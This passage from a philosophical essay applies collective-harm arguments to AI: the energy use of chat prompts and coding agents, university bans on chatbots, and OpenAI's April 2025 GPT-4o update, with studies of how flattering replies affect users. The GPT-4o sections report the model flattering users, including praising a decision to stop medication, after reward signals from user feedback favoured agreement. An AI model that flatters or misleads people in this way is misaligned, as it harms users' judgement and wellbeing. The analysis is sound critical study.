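Emissions are harder to estimate. Elsworth and colleagues report 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent (a unit that converts other greenhouse gases into carbon dioxide) for the median prompt. That figure takes into account the clean energy Google buys, which lowers the emissions attributed to its electricity to 94 grams per kilowatt-hour. The grids that supply its data centres averaged 345 grams, and at that rate the electricity for one prompt emits 0.08 grams. Neither figure is quite right for someone deciding whether to send a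 prompt, because both are based on averages. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) points out that averages divide up the emissions of the existing power mix. The marginal effect of extra work depends on which power stations respond to it, and that varies by region and hour.

Some uses take far more energy. In a reasoning answer, the model works through a problem at length before replying, and Bahi's figure for one is 4.7 Wh, with a range from 1.1 to 34. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) cites an estimate near the top of that range, 33.8 Wh for a long GPT-5 prompt with high reasoning. The biggest increase comes from agents, which call a model repeatedly as they write code, run it and read the results.

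In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, August 2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated the energy use and emissions of his own coding agent. Over eight weeks he typed 1,138 prompts, triggering more than 14,000 calls to the model. His central estimate is 170 kilowatt-hours (kWh), or about 150 Wh per prompt, roughly 600 times as much as a median chat prompt. At that rate, the agent would use about 1,100 kWh a year, a tenth of an average American household's electricity use, and would account for about 370 kilograms of greenhouse gases. That is about half the emissions of a return flight from San Francisco to New York, and about 2% of an average American's yearly footprint.

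These agent figures are much less certain than the chat figures. About 96% of the tokens (word fragments) in Hausfather's logs came from the agent re-reading its own earlier work, and nobody outside the companies knows how much energy that takes. Vartziotis and colleagues ran two estimators on ten weeks of one engineer's logs. They got about 10 kWh from an estimator that ignores re-reading and about 250 kWh from their own, which counts it. They think their figure is at or towards the high end of what is plausible. Per million tokens, the two results are about 10 Wh and 250 Wh, compared with Hausfather's estimate of 53 Wh.

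The table puts the central figures together, charging all electricity at about 0.34 kilograms per kWh.

| Use | Electricity | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| One median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | 0.08 g |
| One agent task | 150 Wh | 50 g |
| Hausfather's year of agent use | 1,100 kWh | 370 kg |
| A billion chat prompts a day for a year | 88 million kWh | 30,000 tonnes |
| A billion agent tasks a day for a year | 55 billion kWh | 19 million tonnes |

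A billion chat prompts a day need only about 10 megawatts of continuous power. About 80,000 people using agents as heavily as Hausfather would need the same amount. The true figure for chat is probably higher, because this estimate uses the median energy per prompt and an accurate total requires the mean. Elsworth and colleagues reasonably chose the median to describe a typical prompt, because a few very long or inefficiently served prompts use a disproportionate share of the energy and pull the mean up.

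*The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that data centres used about 415 billion kWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. The agency expects their emissions to reach about 1% of the world's carbon dioxide by 2030. Chat alone can't account for much of this, but agents could. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each delegated ten tasks a day, the agents would use nearly as much electricity as all the world's data centres were projected to use in 2026.

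### The Sunday drive

The best-known argument that one person's emissions don't matter is Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's *It's Not My Fault* (2005). He imagines driving a fuel-inefficient car just for fun on a Sunday afternoon, and asks whether he has a moral obligation not to. He considers a long list of principles that might support such an obligation and rejects them all. He argues that the drive causes no harm, because global warming will happen whether or not he goes, and his exhaust would do nothing if nobody else were emitting. He compares the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river that is going to flood anyway.

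Sinnott-Armstrong recognizes that an act can help cause a harm without being necessary or sufficient for it. If five people are already pushing a car off a cliff with a passenger locked inside, and three would be enough, a sixth who joins in still clearly helps to cause the death. He thinks this is because the sixth person intends the harm and is doing something unusual, whereas a Sunday driver intends only to enjoy himself and does what millions of others do.

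By that test, a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe causes no climate harm either. But while whether an act is unusual may affect whom we blame, it is hard to see how it could change the effect of the carbon dioxide. The test also has the odd implication that a form of pollution becomes harmless once enough people take it up. That is nearly the reverse of Glover's suggestion that a tiny effect might count as harm only if enough other people add to it.

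Sinnott-Armstrong still thinks that governments have to solve climate change and that individuals should press them to do so. He allows that someone might press governments to act and also enjoy the Sunday drive.

### Triggers

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Shelly Kagan (2011) argues that people who say their act makes no difference have usually forgotten about probability. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he sells 25. Only one customer in 25 affects how many chickens farmers raise and kill, by triggering an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know how many have been sold since the last order has a one in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is that one more chicken suffers.

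The size of the crate drops out. If it takes n acts to trigger n units of harm, and nobody knows how close the next trigger is, then

expected harm of one act = (1/n) × n = 1 unit

Larger steps make each person less likely to make a difference, but they make that difference proportionally larger. If a company adds a rack of servers for every million extra prompts a day, a user who sends one more prompt a day has a one-in-a-million chance of causing it to add a whole rack. Kagan's argument therefore fits the single-act view, because he condemns buying the chicken for what that purchase might do, without appealing to what the customers do together.

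Mark Budolfson (2019), in *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism and the Problem with the Expected Consequences Response*, objects that real supply chains, unlike this butcher, contain buffers. A shop may order a hundred chickens every week, sell between 80 and 95, throw the rest away, and change its order only when sales change a lot. Wholesalers and farms have buffers too. A customer who knows that sales hover around 88 has good reason to think that one more purchase will change nothing, and the chance that it affects a farm's production may be far smaller than one in 25.

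This is a good objection to a careless use of averages. Let H(k) be the total harm when there are k acts. If there are N acts altogether, their marginal effects, taken one after another, must add up to the whole:

[H(1) − H(0)] + [H(2) − H(1)] + … + [H(N) − H(N−1)] = H(N) − H(0)

So the average marginal effect equals the average harm per act, however large the buffers are. If most acts do less than average, a few must do more. But someone choosing today isn't equally likely to be anywhere between the first act and the last, because they know the total will be roughly N, give or take d. Their expected effect is the average slope over that range, [H(N+d) − H(N−d)] / 2d. Budolfson is right that this is close to zero if the harm curve H is flat around N, but if it's steep there, one more act does more expected harm than the average.

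How much difference one prompt makes depends on which part of AI's footprint one means. A power grid can rarely meet extra demand without generating more electricity, because the energy that a chip turns into heat has to come from somewhere. A shop with an unsold chicken can make an extra sale without ordering another. The nearest equivalent on a power grid is a windy night when operators are switching turbines off for lack of demand, so an extra prompt uses power that would otherwise have gone to waste. At other times, a power station somewhere has to burn slightly more fuel.

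If a company has more work than computing capacity, an unsent prompt frees a chip for another job, so total emissions may hardly fall in the short run. This queue of work reduces the effect of one user's restraint in the same way as Budolfson's buffers. The link to training is even less direct. A company will train its next model whether or not one customer stays away, and only a large change in expected revenue is likely to alter its plans. Over several years, though, more use brings in more revenue, which pays for more data centres. One user's effect on construction is therefore uncertain and may be well below the average, while the immediate effect on fuel use is probably close to additive.

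### Harms without a trigger

Kagan's argument depends on there being a trigger somewhere, and he thinks there always is one. He argues that even in cases like the Harmless Torturers, some turn of the switch must change what the victim would say about the pain. Julia Nefsky (2011) denies this in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm*, a reply to Kagan. Like Spiekermann, she thinks a victim's pain may have no sharp steps. If no single turn makes any difference, the chance of causing one is zero, so the expected harm of each turn is also zero.

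Brian Hedden (2020), in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, defends judging acts one at a time but concedes that the trigger argument doesn't cover every case. If the outcome is worse when everyone acts than when nobody does, transitivity (as in Parfit's claim (B)) implies that at some step one more act leads to an outcome that isn't at least as good as the one before. Usually this means the new outcome is worse, and that step is a trigger. But some outcomes may be on a par, meaning that neither is better and they aren't exactly equal, as can happen with two very different careers. If each outcome is on a par with the next, a long series of steps can lead to a clearly worse outcome without any trigger. Infinite stakes are also a problem, because expected values then stop giving useful answers. Hedden replies that parity and infinity are difficult for any theory that compares outcomes,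 not just for the single-act view.

Climate change is a poor example of a harm without triggers, because a heatwave either kills someone or doesn't, and a river either floods or doesn't. The boundaries are plausibly blurred when a person cannot tell whether one pain is worse than another. Nefsky's objection would be stronger if the only harm from a prompt were a slightly less pleasant summer.

John Broome argues in *Against Denialism* (2019) that even tiny emissions have effects, because the atmosphere is so unstable that a very small disturbance grows until it has altered the weather everywhere. After some decades, an extra puff of carbon dioxide will have changed where and when storms and heatwaves occur, killing some people who would have lived and saving others who would have died. Nobody can predict who these people will be, but the carbon dioxide also warms the planet slightly, which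 makes the expected number of deaths a little higher. Over a billion prompts, the random effects largely cancel, while the warming adds up.

In *The Mortality Cost of Carbon*, R. Daniel Bressler (2021) estimated that about 4,400 extra tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause one extra death by the end of the century. His estimate counts only deaths from changes in temperature and assumes that the world warms by about four degrees, so it could be too high or too low. If the estimate is right, one chat prompt has about one chance in 50 billion of causing a death, and a billion prompts a day would cause about seven deaths for each year of use. Hausfather's year of agent use has about one chance in 12,000 of causing a death.

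If each death shortens a life by 30 years, a chat prompt takes away about a fiftieth of a second of somebody's life in expectation, and the year of agent use takes most of a day. Both are harms on the single-act view, but causing them isn't necessarily wrong. A reply that saves its reader a few minutes does far more good than harm. A year of agent use needs a better justification, though valuable work could easily justify it. Saying that no individual makes a difference naturally leads to treating the two harms as equally trivial, which the calculation shows is a mistake.

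In *Climate Matters* (2012), Broome argues that people who emit for their own benefit do an injustice to those they harm, even if the world as a whole comes out ahead. Similarly, it is wrong to damage a stranger's house even if you enjoy it more than the owner minds. His remedy is offsetting, which means paying to prevent or remove as much carbon dioxide as one emits. This works only if the payment actually prevents or removes that much, and many offsets have turned out not to.

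### Wrong without making a difference

Some philosophers think people can have a reason to hold back even if holding back would change nothing. Parfit's appeal to sets of acts is an example, but it faces a question he later raised himself about who belongs to the set. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* (2015), calls this appeal "Weak Participation" and asks why a torturer couldn't say that a button press that makes no difference isn't part of what harms the victim.

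Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) gives a fuller account of what it means to join in. On his view, people act together when each intends to do their part in a shared project. Someone filling a bucket is helping to build the group's sandcastle if they intend it for the castle, but not if they intend to pour it over a friend's head. Those who take part are accountable for what the group does, however much or little difference they make. In one of Kutz's examples, two friends have a picnic, and while one is fetching the drinks, the other ruins a flower bed by spreading the blanket on it. The friend with the drinks did no damage but owes the gardener some response, perhaps an apology or help with the cost, because the two were having the picnic together.

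This doesn't apply to ordinary chatbot users, who share no such project, and Kutz himself counts most environmental damage as "unstructured" harm. Nefsky suggests extending the account to such harm, since there may be a shared project of preventing it that people could join. Her deeper objection is that accountability alone can't show that anyone ought to have acted differently. The friend with the drinks is accountable for the flowers but did nothing wrong. She raises a similar problem for Garrett Cullity's view that it is unfair to leave an important collective task to others. If one person's contribution could do nothing towards the task, it's unclear why fairness would demand it.

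Her own proposal, in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), is that an act can help to bring something about without being decisive. As Kahn restates it, a person has a reason to act when three things are true:

- the act could be part of what brings about a good outcome;
- it is still "up in the air" whether the outcome will happen;
- the outcome might fail to happen partly because too few people act in this way.

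Pouring a pint into the thirsty men's water cart meets these conditions when the cart is half full, but not when it already has enough water. The same is true of refraining from a harmful practice. How much the world will warm is not yet settled, and if it warms a lot, one reason will be that too few people cut their energy use. So users have some reason to avoid pointless prompts, even if none of those prompts would have changed the result.

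It's unclear how much Nefsky's account adds in the climate case. If Broome is right, every emission carries expected harm, and the single-act view can explain the same reason more simply. That view also accounts for how strong the reason is, whereas Nefsky's conditions hold equally for a two-line question and a week of running five agents in parallel. Her account is more useful where there really is no trigger.

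Kahn takes up Nefsky's idea because not everyone will cooperate. In Kahn's lake example, 20 people release chemical A, 30 release B and 40 release C, and a deadly gas forms only if all three are present. Kahn reads Parfit as requiring restraint only from the smallest group that could prevent the harm, which is the 20 who release A. If one of them ignores the duty, six people die. It also seems unfair that the other 70 have no duty. A duty based on Nefsky's conditions applies to all 90, so the deaths can still be prevented if some people refuse.

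The drawback is that many more people have to give something up. Kahn allows exceptions for those with strong reasons to act, and mentions Nefsky's later suggestion that people need only hold back most of the time. People have no duty to hold back when the harm isn't going to happen. For example, if thousands of walkers would destroy a fragile wilderness but clearly aren't coming, a single hiker may cross it.

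Kahn regards restraint as a stopgap and organizing a lasting solution as the main duty. What this duty involves depends on what others are doing, so Kahn doesn't specify it in advance. It might mean joining a party, petitioning a government or starting a new organization. Once effective rules exist, the duty of restraint ends, and people only have to follow the rules and monitor those who administer them.

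A cap on emissions could cancel out most of the effect of an extra prompt. In the European Union, power companies must hand over an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the law limits how many allowances there are. If an extra prompt makes a European power station burn more gas, the station uses up allowances that somebody else could have used. Total emissions stay roughly the same, although the rules for adjusting the number of allowances complicate this. The marginal effect of a prompt sent to a data centre in Frankfurt may therefore be close to zero, while the same prompt adds to emissions in an American state without a cap. Sinnott-Armstrong was surely right that the choice of policy matters more than the Sunday drive, partly because the policy affects how much the drive adds to total emissions.

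### Should a university ban chatbots?

In *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*, Karl de Fine Licht (2025) applies both kinds of argument to the question of whether a single university has strong moral reasons to ban or heavily restrict students' use of generative AI. He also discusses privacy and the poorly paid workers who help train the models, but the structure of the argument is clearest in the case of the climate.

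He first argues that companies build general-purpose models for everyone, so one university's ban would not stop any training run. He adds that AI uses little energy compared with industry and transport, and that its efficiency is improving. He then considers the objection that he is making one of the mistakes Parfit identified. He answers that a single university could not "significantly affect the outcome of climate change", and that even if its students' use adds to the risk, the contribution is in practice "effectively zero".

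That reply doesn't answer the objection. Comparing a university's emissions with global emissions again invites the mistake Parfit identified, since every contribution is close to zero as a share of a large enough total.

If 30,000 students each send ten chat prompts a day for 200 days, they use about 14,000 kWh and cause about five tonnes of emissions, less than a third of the average American's yearly footprint. By Bressler's estimate, those emissions have about a 1 in 900 chance of causing a death. To remove that risk, a ban would deprive 30,000 people of a year's use, and it would work only if they obeyed it. De Fine Licht cites evidence that people whose institutions forbid these tools often keep using them in secret. He is right that emissions from chat don't justify a ban, but the better reason is that the harm is small compared with what students would lose.

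The same reasoning is less reassuring for agents, which were much less widespread when he wrote. If just 1,000 of those students used them as heavily as Hausfather, they would emit about 370 tonnes a year, more than 70 times as much as all 30,000 did by chatting. Those emissions would have about a one in 12 chance of causing a death each year. That effect isn't zero, but it doesn't follow that the university should ban agents, since the work may be worth it and there are cheaper ways to cut the emissions.

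De Fine Licht also argues that AI might save energy overall. He cites a finding that a model produces text or images with 130 to 2,900 times less carbon than a person doing the same work. Such comparisons typically count a share of the human writer's everyday emissions, such as those from heating and meals, which continue when a chatbot does the writing. Using AI to run buildings or power grids better could produce real savings, but that gives a university little reason to welcome every student use of a chatbot.

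He then considers the arguments that don't depend on making a difference, including Kutz's complicity, Nefsky's shared responsibility and the Kantian thought that no university could want all the others to excuse themselves in the same way. He replies that the harms come from how particular companies operate and aren't built into AI. A university can respond by choosing better suppliers, pressing for cleaner power and teaching students to use the tools well. This seems right, because Nefsky's conditions give a reason to help prevent the harm, and a ban is only one way to help.

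His last argument is weaker. If taking part in a harmful system gave universities a strong reason to ban chatbots, he says, it would also give them one to ban computers, because mining the materials for computers damages the environment and exploits workers. Since a university could hardly function without computers, he concludes that the reasoning must be faulty. But the argument he is attacking gives universities only a "pro tanto" reason for a ban, meaning one that other considerations can outweigh. A university could accept that it has such a reason to ban computers and still keep them because the case for having them is overwhelming. It would have to weigh chatbots separately, and might reach a different answer.

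De Fine Licht's conclusion is therefore more defensible than some of his arguments for it. He makes more progress when he considers universities acting together. AI companies depend on universities for customers and future staff, so a coalition of them has influence that no single university has. He thinks universities plausibly have a duty to use that influence, which in Kahn's terms is a duty to organize. One obvious request is for information about energy use, since Hausfather found in August 2026 that Anthropic, whose agent he was using, had published no energy figures per prompt or per token.

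A university could also reduce its emissions without forbidding anything. On the logs that Vartziotis and colleagues studied, a large model needed about ten times as much energy as a small one for the same calls, so sending routine work to small models would help. Starting each task in a new session, so that the agent had less to reread, would have cut the estimated energy by up to about 60%.

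## The flattering GPT-4o update and which act to judge

With electricity use, it is fairly clear who acts, because each user decides whether to send a prompt. When the harm comes from what the model writes, it is harder to say who acts or what counts as one act. An April 2025 update to ChatGPT is a good case for working this out, because it changed the tone of a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people used, and OpenAI published two accounts of how this happened.

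### What happened in April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April. Users soon complained that it praised them whatever they said. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told it had potential. *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* (Gerken) describes a Reddit user who reported telling the chatbot about a decision to stop taking medication and getting the reply "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey". Researchers use the term sycophancy for flattering users or agreeing with them more than the facts justify.

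OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of the two accounts. OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. No single thumbs-up could have changed the model much, but together they probably helped to make it flatter people.

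Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on standard sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test. Some expert testers, who chat with each model before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. The company released the update because the users in the A/B test seemed to like it, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

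OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But when Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times, three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both accounts could be true if nobody recorded the concern as a formal test result, but the difference matters when deciding how much OpenAI is to blame.

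By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it edited ChatGPT's system prompt, its standing instructions, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from the same week, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Many of them won't have opened it in those few days, or will have asked for something that left little room for flattery, such as a unit conversion.

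### What flattery does to people's judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the largest effects in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average.

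They then asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Some talked to a version that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and the others to a version that didn't. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted it more. When participants wrote to the other person in a quarrel, 75% of those who had received the critical response apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the flattering one.

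These experiments compared flattery with disapproval, so the criticism may explain some of the difference. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included one and reported smaller effects. In an experiment with 1,099 people, users were no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict after a single conversation with a flattering chatbot than after one with a neutral chatbot.

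Their main experiment lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants, most of whom discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. By the end, those with the flattering version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. They were also more inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot, relative to friends and family. They didn't spend less time with other people, and their intellectual humility didn't detectably change.

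The evidence on politics is similarly mixed. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people, in which brief conversations with flattering chatbots made political attitudes more extreme and more certain. But Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, point out that the standard models in that research had no such effect, and that the shifts came from models deliberately made more sycophantic or more disagreeable.

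Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment is the best reason to doubt that ordinary flattery makes people's decisions worse overall. They gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, such as dividing an investment portfolio or predicting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, either chatted with an AI or didn't, and then decided. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected it to push people apart. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot helped because it also passed on useful information, and because users who expect flattery allow for it.

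This is good news about chatbots, but it doesn't show that the April update was harmless. The experiment compared a flattering chatbot with no chatbot, whereas the update replaced one version of a useful chatbot with a more flattering one. When Conlon and Schwardmann made a chatbot more flattering, people's choices converged less, but still at least as much as without a chatbot. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports that a less sycophantic chatbot corrected more of novices' mistaken beliefs than a more sycophantic one did. If people allow for the flattery they are used to, flattery should mislead them most when it suddenly increases, as it did in April 2025.

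None of these experiments compared the April version with the one it replaced. A reasonable guess is that the April version slightly worsened the judgement of the average user who asked it for personal advice and had no effect on most other users.

### The single reply

Someone who thinks something went wrong could find the fault in a single reply, in the series of replies to one user, in the model's general tendency to flatter, or in OpenAI's decision to release the update.

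If the single reply is the act, the best candidate for the agent is the running copy of the model that wrote it, though whether such a copy is an agent at all is controversial. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that each of what he calls the "quasi-agents" people talk to is tied to the memory of a particular conversation. A quasi-agent is neither the abstract model nor the hardware.

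This quasi-agent can see only the current conversation and whatever the system has stored about the user. That is sometimes enough to recognize harmful flattery. A reply that congratulates someone on giving up their medication is reckless whatever happens in other conversations. But most flattery is harder to recognize. If someone has resigned from a job and the chatbot says this took courage, that may be true. Cheng and colleagues note that there is usually no external fact to check this sort of affirmation against.

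One such reply also usually has almost no effect, with occasional exceptions like the medication case. Anyone who judges replies one at a time will therefore catch the scandalous ones and approve most of the others, including many that an unbiased adviser would not have given.

### The run of replies to one user

Flattery may matter more when the same person gets a lot of it. In the three-week experiment, users of the flattering chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, even though Ibrahim and colleagues wiped the chat history after every conversation. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) shows in simulations how repeated agreement could lead even a perfectly rational user to a false belief. Simulated users who suspected the chatbot was flattering them reached false beliefs less often, but generally still more often than with a chatbot that made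 things up regardless of their beliefs.

It is unclear which agent gives a series of replies. Suppose someone began a conversation on the Wednesday before the update and continued it on the Saturday, so that two versions of GPT-4o wrote the replies. Chalmers holds that the agent persists through the whole conversation thread, so the user was talking to one agent throughout. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) defends a rival view, that the agent is one model running on one conversation, so a new agent took over when the model changed.

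On either view, the three-week experiment had no single agent, because each session was a separate conversation with no memory of the last. If only agents in these two senses can act, then nobody carried out the whole course of flattery that left people less satisfied with their friends. It seems more natural to say that the chatbot's operator did, since it offered the user the same service every time.

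The operator also knows more than a running copy of the model does. A copy can reread a long conversation and might notice that it has agreed with everything, but it normally can't see how the user was doing a month ago. OpenAI could have studied this, and in its first account of the update it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and neglected how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

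The average effect of a run is still modest, if the fifth of a standard deviation found after three weeks is typical. The effect was far worse for some of the heaviest users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day and lost touch with reality.

### The disposition

A disposition to flatter is a tendency to give certain replies to certain kinds of message, so it shows up in how often the model gives those replies. That rate can be damning even when no single reply is. Any one of the Reddit posters might have had a good case that the other readers missed, but it isn't believable that half of them did.

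A disposition is also much easier to test for than the harm it causes. Suppose that one in a hundred of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users asked about a quarrel while the update was live, and that the extra flattery stopped one in 200 of those people from apologizing. That is a fiftieth of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found in people's messages, but it would mean 25,000 fewer apologies. A trial would need more than a hundred thousand people in each group to detect such a small effect reliably, and some way of finding out who apologized. Testing a model for flattery takes only a list of questions. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models and counted the supporting and opposing arguments in the replies. In their main experiment, people's choices converged less on tasks where the chatbot's first reply was more supportive.

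The difficulty is that a disposition isn't an act. The obvious agent would be the model, meaning the file of numbers that all the copies share. But Chalmers denies that the model is the individual we talk to, partly because it doesn't change during a conversation, as a running instance does. *The Artificial Self*, however, treats the instance, the model and the persona (the character that the model presents) as equally coherent ways to define the individual. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) observes that ordinary users feel able to recognize a chatbot's character without settling these questions. People did something similar in April 2025, when they compared screenshots online and saw that ChatGPT had become a flatterer.

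So it makes sense to evaluate the disposition, but not to blame it. The disposition also helps with a problem in Parfit's appeal to sets of acts, which was how to decide which acts belong to the set. Here the set consists of the replies that this version of the model was disposed to give, so its boundary is clear.

### The release decision

OpenAI is easy to identify as the agent behind the release decision, because it is a company with procedures for making decisions. Its employees disagreed beforehand, but the launch was still one act by the company, just as a parliament's decision is one act even when the vote is split.

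OpenAI could also know things that no copy of its model could. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which its competitor Anthropic sets out how its model Claude should behave, makes this point about Anthropic. It tells Claude to avoid sycophancy, and adds that the company sees patterns across many interactions which "individual conversations may not reveal". OpenAI had favourable test results, but the user trial was poor evidence about sycophancy because people tend to like being flattered. Given a choice of three chatbots, 55% of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants wanted to continue with the flattering one. A trial that measures whether users like a model and come back to it will therefore tend to favour a flatterer, whether or not it gives better advice.

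That makes the expert testers' unease more important. OpenAI also knew about the general danger, since its own guidelines warned against it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. It seems fair to say that OpenAI should have known, but that is a charge of negligence, which is much less serious than a charge of knowingly harming users.

The effect of the release is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if OpenAI had kept the old version. This is smaller than the total effect of all the flattery, because the old version flattered people too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these updates included the March version that OpenAI went back to. They also report that the company didn't want to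 go back any further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

By this reasoning, restoring the March version was a second release decision, and OpenAI is also responsible for it. That decision may have mattered more, because GPT-4o remained the default until August, when the less flattering GPT-5 replaced it. If the March version's flattery did only a tenth as much harm per day as the April version's, forty days of it would do as much harm as four days of the April version.

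### Whether the replies form one act

Whether one agent or many gave the replies decides which of Parfit's torture cases applies. Suppose a user gets twenty slightly flattering replies in twenty conversations. If a different agent gave each reply, the case resembles the Harmless Torturers, and to explain what any of the twenty did wrong we must either count imperceptible effects or appeal to what they did together. If one agent gave all twenty, the case resembles the Bad Old Days, and the total effect of that agent's acts explains the wrong without appeal to a group.

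An agent who gives one flattering reply to each of a hundred million people is closer to the Single Torturer, whom many people excuse because nobody can feel the difference he makes. But the harms of flattery are often all or nothing, since a person either apologizes or doesn't, and either keeps taking the medication or stops. As with the rice, most users lose nothing and a few lose something that matters to them, so an agent who is answerable for all the replies can't claim that every effect was imperceptible.

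The objection to this is that no single agent gave the replies. The running copies of GPT-4o made no joint decision, so by Kahn's test they look like many separate agents. A copy that praised one user's cafe did nothing to make another copy praise another user's resignation.

Attempts to count AI agents don't clearly overturn this. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, discusses whether seventeen running instances of Claude are one agent or seventeen, and proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. The copies of GPT-4o are hard to classify by that test, since they had the same general tendencies but quite different information about what was going on. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) treats a group as one agent when its joint behaviour can be successfully predicted by assuming that it rationally pursues goals.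 Someone could have predicted GPT-4o's replies fairly well by assuming that the copies were jointly trying to please as many users as possible. But the same assumption would predict the behaviour of a thousand human flatterers who had never met, so predictive success can't be enough for the kind of unity that matters here.

The reply to the objection is that the copies shared a cause, which OpenAI chose. It picked the reward signals, picked this version over the other candidates and gave it to everyone. It could also change all the copies at once, as it did on the Sunday night by editing one set of instructions. So there was another act, the release, whose effects included all of the extra flattery. The shared cause doesn't prove that the copies were a single agent, since a thousand torturers who took the same training course are still a thousand torturers. But the single-act view can condemn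 the release without settling how many agents wrote the replies.

Someone who teaches torturers could say that the trainees were free to refuse, but OpenAI can't say much like that about copies of a model it had trained to answer as they did. Users were free to ignore the praise, which reduces OpenAI's responsibility somewhat, though it would reduce it more if they had known that the chatbot had changed. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

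This solution works for one company at a time. Cheng and colleagues found flattery in all 11 models they tested, from several developers. Someone who asks three companies' chatbots about the same quarrel may get a little encouragement from each. No release decision covers all three chatbots, so the companies are in the position of the Harmless Torturers. A company that makes its chatbot less flattering may also lose users to the other two.

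## Rare serious harm in ordinary chatbot use

Flattery usually does each person little or no harm, but a chatbot's replies occasionally contribute to something much worse, such as a psychotic episode or a suicide. As with the advice about rice, a few people are badly hurt while nearly everyone else is fine. The puzzle about pain too small to feel doesn't apply to these harms, but people commonly make the mistake of ignoring them because they are so unlikely in any one conversation.

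This was the third of Parfit's five mistakes, and he illustrated it with nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less. Suppose that each component of a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance, on any day, of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. There are many components and many reactors, so before long the engineers have run this risk a million times. If each failure has probability p and is independent of the others, the probability of at least one failure in n trials is

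1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at one in a million, this comes to 63% after a million trials and 95% after three million.

A chatbot developer is in the engineers' position, except that the result is a steady series of separate tragedies rather than one explosion. The developer also can't find the risk through ordinary testing. If it checks 10,000 conversations and finds no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000 (the top of the 95% confidence interval). At a hundred million conversations a day, that rate would mean 30,000 harmful ones. Estimating rates this low requires a very large number of records of real use.

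### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1,499,397 conversations, a random sample of those that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They were looking for what they call disempowerment. In their sense, a conversation disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs less accurate, leads them to value judgements that aren't really their own, or leads them to act against their values. A transcript seldom reveals whether any of this happened, so they mainly rated the potential for it, in three forms:

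- **Reality distortion.** The chatbot may give the user a false picture of the world. In a severe case it confirms a delusion, for instance that the government is plotting against the user.
- **Value judgement distortion.** The user lets the chatbot decide what is right or wrong. In a severe case the user trusts its moral judgement above their own on many subjects.
- **Action distortion.** The user lets the chatbot make personal decisions or write personal messages. In a severe case this covers many decisions in different parts of the user's life.

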